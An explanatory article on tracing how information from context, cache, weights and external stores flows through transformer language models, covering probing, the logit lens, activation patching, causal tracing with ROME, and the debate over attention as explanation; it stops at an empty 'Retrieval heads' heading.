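# Tracing how stored and retrieved information enters later computation in language models

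## Where a transformer keeps information and what tracing must show

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The original transformer translated text, using one half to read the source sentence and the other to write the translation. Most current language models keep only the writing half, which continues whatever text it receives.

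The information behind a transformer's answer can come from its input text, from an outside file or database, or from training, which stores information in the model's weights (the numbers that define the network). Tracing means following that information from its source, through the model's intermediate computations, to the answer. Researchers do this because the answer alone seldom shows where the information came from. A model that correctly names the drug in a patient's file may have taken the name from the file or produced the usual drug for that disease.

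The example prompt is "The red box holds a key. The blue box holds a coin. The red box holds a", and the right continuation is "key". The model cannot have learned from training what an invented box contains, so a reliable answer has to draw on the first sentence. Quotation marks distinguish the word "key" in this prompt from a key, which is one of the vectors that attention uses.

### One prompt, layer by layer

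If every word and full stop counts as one token, the prompt has 19 tokens. "Key" is token 6, "coin" is token 13 and the closing "a" is token 19. The model starts by looking up a learned vector for each token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, as a reference case. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It gives each token a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. Newer models are far larger, and many handle position differently, but most follow the same plan.

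The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds until a later layer removes it. Any vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position is called an activation.

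Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*:

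$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to mix the value vectors, passes the mixture through a fourth learned matrix, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at *i*:

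$$\text{output}_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine what a position contributes given its weight. The sum excludes positions after *i*, so token 6 can never receive anything from token 13.

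The second part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compare this to a lookup. Each of the 3,072 units responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its own fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. A common hypothesis is that much of what a model learned in training, such as countries' capitals, enters the computation here.

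After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at token 19 by a final matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then exponentiates and normalises these scores, as in attention, to give probabilities. Much of the tracing literature depends on splitting a score, such as the one for "key", into contributions from single heads and MLP layers. This is possible because every component adds its output to the residual stream, provided the model's normalisation steps are treated as constant scalings.

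Several layers must contribute for "key" to rank first. Token 6's initial vector encodes the word "key" but contains nothing about a red box. A head in an early layer could copy "red" from token 2 to token 6. In a later layer, the key vector at token 6 would then reflect "red" and match a query at token 19 that also reflects "red". The value vector would carry "key" to token 19. This is one route the architecture allows, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model uses it.

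### Prefill, generation and the key-value cache

The model processes all 19 tokens of the prompt in one parallel pass, the prefill. It then generates one token at a time. It picks "key", appends it as token 20, computes its activations and predicts token 21. Computing each new token's activations requires the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. As *Moment-KV* (2026) explains, a prompt of *M* tokens followed by *T* generated tokens leaves *M* + *T* entries in the cache, and each entry includes a key and a value for every layer.

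The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports a cache of about 557 MB for a context of roughly 3,800 tokens in Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. That is about 147 KB per token, or just under 3 MB for the 71-character box prompt.

Pakniyat proves that a model working from its cache gives exactly the output it would give if it processed the whole text again. The proof depends on the rule that no position receives anything from later ones, so the activations at all earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives. The model therefore computed the activations at token 6 without any influence from the blue box or the question, and token 19 can only take from token 6 what was already there.

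Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that a layer's keys and values are computed from the residual stream at that layer by fixed operations, so caching them speeds up generation but adds no information. They generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters and got identical tokens. The result should also hold for larger models because it follows from the design. In layers that attend only to a recent window of text, rebuilding the keys also requires the token's position within the window. For tracing, the cache therefore belongs with the context, because it is the form in which earlier text remains available to later tokens.

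### Weights, context and external stores

Knowledge from training is stored in the weights. It lasts as long as that version of the model, is the same for every user, and doesn't change with ordinary use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose testing for it by switching off all retrieval and tools, leaving out any supporting text, and checking whether the model still gives the answer reliably. Given only "The red box holds a", a model may well produce "key" occasionally, since boxes in stories sometimes hold keys, but it will not do so reliably.

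The context is the text that the model is processing, along with the cached states computed from it. It lasts until the conversation ends or the text outgrows the window, which is 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small. If the text outgrows the window, the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Cached states can outlive a single request, because companies keep them for reuse when a later request opens with exactly the same text. OpenAI sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes for its recent models, with 12 hours available at a higher price. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its default lifetime is five minutes, restarted with each use, and the paid option is one hour. If the application resends the text after the states expire, a new prefill rebuilds them, and the user loses time and money but no information.

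An external store is a database or a set of files outside the model, and its entries last until someone deletes them. They normally reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a typical arrangement, in which the model, Claude, requests a view of a directory of notes and the developer's application returns a listing. Claude then requests one of the files, and the application returns its contents as text in the conversation, with line numbers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works similarly. According to Anthropic, each session starts with an empty context, and the software loads the notes from earlier sessions at the beginning. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes the general pattern for agents, where a retrieval step selects entries and formats them for the model, for example as text snippets.

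Suppose the sentence about the red box has been stored in such a file since last week. By the time the model answers, the sentence has been added to the context as tokens and gone through prefill like any other text. Zhang and colleagues call this a dual identity, external in origin and contextual in operation. A trace inside the network can start only at those tokens, so it gives no information about how the search found the file or about the entries it did not return.

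Some designs do not use text at this point. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists systems that condense earlier material into special memory tokens or compressed keys and values, and *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with a fixed number of memory slots. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super replace the cache in some layers with a fixed-size recurrent state. Every token updates that state (Fu, Liu and colleagues, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026), so it may have no entry that belongs to "key" alone.

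### A working definition of memory

Zhang and colleagues define memory in a language model as a persistent state, written during training or inference, that later computation can address and that stably influences the output. The definition covers both weights and cached states. An external store, such as a search program or a cache, counts only if what it returns enters the computation and reproducibly affects the answer.

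To meet the definition on the box prompt, tracing must show three things. First, prefill wrote a state at or after token 6 that links "key" to the red box. Second, the computation at token 19 selects that state rather than the one for the blue box. Third, the choice of "key" depends on that state, both on this prompt and on similar ones. "Persistent" is a loose term here, since the state only needs to last for 13 more tokens.

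This standard is deliberately minimal. Unlike some philosophical accounts, it does not require experience of the past or awareness of remembering. Its advantage is that an experiment can show whether each part is met.

### Five claims of increasing strength

Papers on memory in transformers often describe their findings in terms that fit a different kind of result. No standard scale exists for such claims, and the ordering here is only meant to help compare experiments. The example source span, the earlier text whose influence a researcher wants to trace, is "The red box holds a key."

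1. The information is present. Activations at or after token 6 contain the fact that "key" goes with the red box. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations.
2. A later position attends to it. Some head at token 19 gives a large weight to the position that holds the fact.
3. Its content is carried into a later activation. What the head adds at token 19 identifies "key", as opposed to "coin" or any other object.
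4. That activation affects the output by this route. If researchers change what travels along this path and nothing else, the probability of "key" changes.
5. The model remembers. Something written earlier persisted, the later computation addressed it, and the output depended on it, reliably and across variations of the prompt.

Presence is the easiest to show and to overrate. The activations at token 13 contain "coin", quite possibly together with "blue", but a model that answers correctly may give token 13 almost no attention weight from token 19. The fact about the blue box is then present but unused. The same can happen to a fact that the answer needs. Zhang and colleagues note that models often make poor use of passages in the middle of a long text, although those passages are fully available to attention. It also matters which information is present. Showing that token 6 encodes the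 word "key" is trivial, since the model put it there in the first step, but showing that it encodes "key, in the red box" would be a finding.

A high attention weight shows where a head takes its input from, but not what it takes. Ferrando and colleagues caution that weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head at token 19 gives token 6 a weight of 0.8 and token 1 a weight of 0.2. If the value vector at token 6 has length 0.1 and the one at token 1 has length 2, the contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so most of what arrives comes from token 1. Even a large contribution from token 6 might convey only that a noun stood there, not which noun. Token 19 can also receive "key" while hardly attending to token 6, if an earlier head has copied the word to the full stop at token 7 and token 19 attends to that. A claim about attention or transport therefore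 has to specify its positions and layers.

Even if "key" arrives in the residual stream at token 19, a later layer may cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units cancel what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. "Key" may also have no effect on any later component, or the model may produce "key" through a different path, which is why the fourth claim includes the words "by this route". A researcher could replace the cached states at token 6 with those for "ring" and find that the model still answers "key", because the tokens after token 6 already hold the information needed for the answer. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports a result of this kind, in which refreshing the cached states of a changed piece of text recovered almost none of the change in the model's decision, while recomputing the states after that text recovered all of the change.

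Showing that a stored state affects the output through a known path is not enough to show memory. Suppose a model always repeats the first object mentioned. On the box prompt, a head carries "key" from token 6 to token 19, the output depends on it, and every test of that path succeeds. If the last sentence is changed to "The blue box holds a", the model still answers "key". It used a stored state but did not select that state by box, so it would be wrong to say it remembers what the red box holds. Only varying the prompt reveals this. Even success on every variation would not show that the model retained the fact from before the current context. If an application pasted in the first sentence from last week's notes, the file preserved the fact over the week, and the model computed the cached states during the latest prefill.

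## Information that can be read out versus information that is used

To train a probe for the object in the red box, a researcher runs the model on many versions of the box prompt with different objects, saves the activation at the same position and layer each time, and labels it with the object. The probe is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the activation alone. Most probes are linear, so the score for each label is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The language model does not change. If the probe also succeeds on new prompts, the activation contained information about the object.

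A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that succeeds by detecting word frequency, which correlates with them. Powerful probes may also compute the property themselves or memorise the labels, as Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. Researchers therefore use control tasks, in which the same kind of probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If it does equally well on these, its accuracy on the original task reveals little about the language model.

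Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the information that the probe recovers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream recovered the right value on 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a made-up example in which information reaches a model's output scores but never affects its answer. Suppose the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final activation is simply *Z*. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The score for answer 1 is therefore −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1. Both are below 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, yet anyone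 who sees the scores can work out *Z* exactly.

Models also differ in how much they use the information that can be read out of them. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the category above a concept could often be read from Qwen3 14B with reasonable accuracy, but the directions that revealed it only weakly affected the model's predictions. In two smaller Llama models, both the accuracy and the effect on predictions were fairly high. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse pattern in vision transformers that count objects in images. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer, so a failed probe is weak evidence that an activation doesn't matter.

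### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no trained classifier. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_i^{(l)}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_i^{(l)})\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub><sup>(l)</sup>* is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, norm is the model's final normalisation and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's feasibility to the additive structure of the residual stream. On the box prompt, "key" might rank 900th at token 19 after layer 4 and first after layer 9, which would show roughly when the prediction formed. A low rank in an early layer would not show that "key" was missing, since the model may represent it there in directions that *W<sub>U</sub>*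 does not read.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the lens to the last token of a subject's name. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. A prompt usually asks for only one of these attributes, so much of the information the lens displays is not part of the answer.

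### A transformer that matches brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies a task whose required quantities are explicit, whereas in ordinary text they are hard to identify. Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket not yet closed. The basic version had 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and activations of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. When a bracket and its partner were at least ten positions apart, the models still chose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time.

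The study tracked three quantities. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and its type determines which closing bracket is correct.

The stack top was the easiest to read out. A probe on the residual stream identified it with 100% accuracy, even on unusually long or deeply nested strings. The second layer's head also gave its position an attention weight of 0.98 to 0.997, compared with about 0.013 if attention were spread evenly. For depth, the probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 on ordinary test strings, 0.38 on deeper ones and 0.18 on longer ones. For distance, the correlations were 0.35, 0.19 and 0.18. The distance probe captured some of the ordering, but its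 errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average. Sharma and colleagues call all three quantities strongly decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

To test for use, they removed the directions that the probes had found. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had introduced this kind of test in 2021 as amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that earlier work found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much a task depends on the property. The removal subtracts from an activation *h* the part that lies along *r* chosen directions:

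$$h' = h - P_r h$$

Removing the depth direction left accuracy unchanged on four harder versions of the task, which had up to 40 bracket types or nesting up to 18 deep. The depth probe had explained 71% to 89% of the variation on these versions, so depth was clearly decodable. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed up to 32 of the 64 available directions and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

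| Directions removed | Change in accuracy: distance directions | Change in accuracy: random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing the top eight distance directions barely reduced the model's accuracy, while removing eight random directions cut it by nearly half. Random directions overlap with whatever the model uses. When 16 or more directions were removed, the drops varied so widely around their averages that the comparison is less informative.

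Next, Sharma and colleagues prevented each position from attending to the stack top in the second layer. On the harder versions, accuracy for distant pairs fell by 0.967, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Cutting a randomly chosen connection instead lowered it by only 0.014.

They also looked for the step at which the opening bracket's type reaches the closing position. They changed the type of an opening bracket and then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. At the closing position, copying the residual stream from before the second layer's attention restored none of the original behaviour, and copying it from just after restored all of it. They note in an appendix that full restoration is guaranteed after this attention step, because no later step brings in information from other positions. The informative result is therefore that copying from before the attention step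 restored nothing.

The model may still use depth or distance. The probes read the residual stream after the second layer, when attention has already retrieved the bracket. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that these directions help select the position. But they report no comparison with removing random directions for this test, so general damage to the model may explain some of the fall.

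Removing the stack-top direction from the residual stream also did much less harm than cutting the attention, probably because the removal left some of the information in place. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream, so the bracket's type has to pass through it. Sharma and colleagues conclude instead that the model uses the stack top in the attention pattern, not in the residual stream. *Decodability is Not Causality* notes that a removal has to be complete for the property in question and selective enough to spare everything else. One way to check completeness is to train a new probe on the altered activations.

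Models that behave alike can also depend on different connections. One training run solved the bracket task with attention in the first layer instead of the second. The same architecture also learned to match verbs to their subjects in simple English sentences. Cutting attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs, and the fourth failed only when the connection was cut in both layers. All these models are tiny, and both tasks depend on fetching a single item. Sharma and colleagues caution that tasks combining several quantities could show less of a split between what can be decoded and what the model uses.

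### Activation patching and recovery

Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. On the box prompt it takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The model favours "key".
2. In the corrupted run, the first sentence reads "The red box holds a ring." The model now favours "ring".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value, for example the residual stream at token 7 after layer 5. The later layers then compute as usual.

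A convenient measure of the output is the logit difference, the score for "key" minus the score for "ring" before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it and scale the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

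Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch reproduces three quarters of the difference between the runs.

A patch's recovery depends on the measure used. If "key" and "ring" were the only possible answers, the probability of "key" would be 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.92 after the patch. Measured by probability, the same patch would have a recovery of 0.93. Probability flattens out near 1, which hides differences between strong effects.

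Recovery values for different activations need not add up to 1, and several activations may each recover 0.75. A recovery of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the activation holds three quarters of the fact. A patch that moves the output further from the clean run's output gives a negative value, and one that overshoots the clean run's output gives a value above 1.

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and position. The setup guarantees some of the results. Restoring token 6's vector before the first layer gives a recovery of 1 because it undoes the only change to the prompt. Restoring token 19's vector after the last layer also gives a recovery of 1 because the model computes its next-token scores from that vector alone. The useful results come from the layers in between, where the effect moves from one position to another.

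*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "key" for "ring" finds activations that depend on the object. Changing the final "red" to "blue" finds activations that depend on which box the last sentence is about. Neither change would reveal a component that only detects that a noun should come next, because that component behaves the same way in both runs.

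### Ablation, attention knockout and path patching

Ablation starts from a normal run and removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, which deletes everything in it, including the object, the language of the text and the type of sentence. Another version substitutes the component's average output over many texts, and a third substitutes its output on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that the third version is preferable because zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that could really occur.

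Attention knockout removes a connection instead of a component. To stop position *i* from attending to position *j*, the researcher sets the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then gives *j* zero weight and spreads the weight over the remaining positions. Geva and colleagues applied this to all heads in a window of neighbouring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If only one layer were blocked, the layers next to it could still move the same information.

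Geva and colleagues tested each model on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The method tests only direct connections, so on the box prompt it would miss the indirect path through token 7.

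Path patching restricts an intervention to one route. Ordinarily, patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and a later head, B, reads A's output. A might affect the answer through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases.

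A researcher can separate the routes by which component A affects a model's answer. To test the route through a later component B, the researcher computes the input B would receive if only A's output had changed. B gets that input, while every other component that reads from A gets the original one. If the answer changes, A acts through B. To test the direct route, the researcher sends A's changed output only to the final scores.

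### Sufficient and necessary activations

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that the two methods can give very different results.

For example, suppose an early head copies the fact about the red box from token 6 to token 7, and token 19 needs only one of the two copies. The corrupted prompt opens with "The red box is quite old.", which has the same number of tokens as the original first sentence but names no object. All patches come after the layer that makes the copy.

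| Copy at token 6 | Copy at token 7 | Model answers "key" |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes |
| present | absent | yes |
| absent | present | yes |
| absent | absent | no |

The corrupted run lacks both copies, and restoring either one brings back "key". The clean run has both, and removing either one changes nothing because the other is sufficient. A researcher who removed activations one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy matters, and would find the dependence only by removing both together.

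The result depends on the details of the set-up. Removing the fact from token 6 before the copying step would also prevent the copy at token 7. If the corrupted prompt said "ring", restoring one copy would leave "key" at one position and "ring" at the other, so the answer would depend on how strongly each one affects the output. Some models also compensate after an ablation, which can make an important component look unnecessary.

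A model may need two pieces of information together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Removing either word's contribution breaks the completion, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that an automated search finds only one of the two components if it restores them one at a time and leaves each restored when nothing happens.

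### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known early use of patching was to study knowledge from training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They applied their version of patching, which they named causal tracing, to 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly.

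In the corrupted run, they kept the words but added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of those vectors. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points, a recovery of about 0.47 of the total effect.

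To separate the MLP layers from attention, they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The MLP peak is labelled layer 17 but covers a window from layer 13 to layer 22. The peak is also an average, so individual subjects can differ. For "Windows Media Player", the activations that mattered were at "Windows", not at the last word.

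Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model knows about a subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by writing false facts into a single MLP layer with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. The vector *k*<sub>\*</sub> represents the subject and *v*<sub>\*</sub> the new fact, and neither is one of attention's keys or values. The edit is

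$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \hat{W}k_*=v_*$$

Λ is the vector that satisfies the second equation. The matrix *C* describes which inputs the layer receives on ordinary text, and using it minimizes the disturbance to other lookups.

In tests on 7,500 false statements, the edited model ranked the new answer above the true one almost every time, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. The edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token. This matched the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

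The tracing peak depended on the type of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda replaced subjects with similar ones instead of adding noise, the clear peak near layer 16 nearly disappeared. They used 145 pairs of prompts, with replacements such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Across different window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by producing unnatural activations, though they do not claim that the original peak was an illusion.

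### Where tracing points and where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well editing a fact there works. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at that location. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

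ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, which left far more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

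Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model carries factual information as it processes a prompt, but not where a change to the weights will be most effective. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on short English prompts and warn that larger models may behave differently.

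Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed part of this result on three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Editing the components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model. They had more success targeting the MLP layers that retrieve a fact rather than the later components that turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, they chose the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport rapidly became more accurate. For other facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed the components writing the answer.

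Edits to those layers held up better than other kinds of edit when the questions became multiple-choice, and they were harder to undo. After retraining on half of the original facts, the model recovered less of the other half. Localisation can therefore help with editing, but only if it identifies the retrieval step, and the benefit shows mainly in tests that go beyond the original wording.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They repeated an experiment that used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and shifted their activations to make the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of shift at random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special. But when they optimised the edit for each set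 of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the probe results. An edit can evidently produce a behaviour at a place with no special role in it, so ROME's success in the middle layers is weak evidence that the model had stored its facts there.

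## Attention weight versus information transferred

An attention head has two jobs. Its query and key matrices, known together as the query-key circuit, select positions, and its value and output matrices, the output-value circuit, determine what it copies from them. The direct effect of position *j* on the score of an answer token *y* is the product of the two circuits' results:

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\big(x_jW_VW_O\cdot u_y\big)$$

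Here *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the residual stream at position *j* as the head reads it, and *W<sub>V</sub>W<sub>O</sub>* is the output-value circuit. The vector *u<sub>y</sub>* is the part of the model's final matrix that produces the score for *y*.

Suppose a head at token 19 of the box prompt gives a weight of 0.9 to token 1, "The", and 0.1 to token 6, "key". With a weight of 1, the vector from token 1 would raise the score for "key" by 0.1, and the vector from token 6 would raise it by 5. The actual contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Token 6 therefore supplies about 85% of the head's effect on the score for "key", although it receives only 10% of the head's attention.

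This mismatch occurs in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that many of its heads attend strongly to full stops, commas and the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and most of these apparently large contributions disappeared. For separators, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so higher weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. This fits an earlier suggestion that a head attends to separators when it has no information to retrieve, since its weights must sum to one. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with low weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors.

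Length is still an incomplete measure, because a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on "key". This is why the formula above uses the answer's direction.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights reveal before most of these methods existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the results in a single attention step. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the words with high weights should affect it most, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

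Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights match other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights would change the prediction. Neither held consistently. The correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. For one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

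Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Finding a second set of weights also doesn't rule out the first as one explanation among several. And some of the tasks hardly needed attention, so changing the weights on them cannot show much about attention in general. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with equal weights on every word, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on one news task was 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights.

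"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a test in which the learned attention weights were given to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the network's F1 score was 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On a similar task for anaemia, however, the weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere did just as well.

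Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation, but the type of network also mattered. Jain and Wallace found correlations of 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step. A recurrent network has already mixed the words before that step, so its vector for "was" may contain information from "waste". The same happens in a transformer after the first layer, as when token 7 of the box prompt holds a copy of "key". *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of these studies used classifiers rather than models that generate text. For tracing, it is safe to conclude that a weight shows how much of one position's value vector a head took, but not which word that content came from.

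### Retrieval heads

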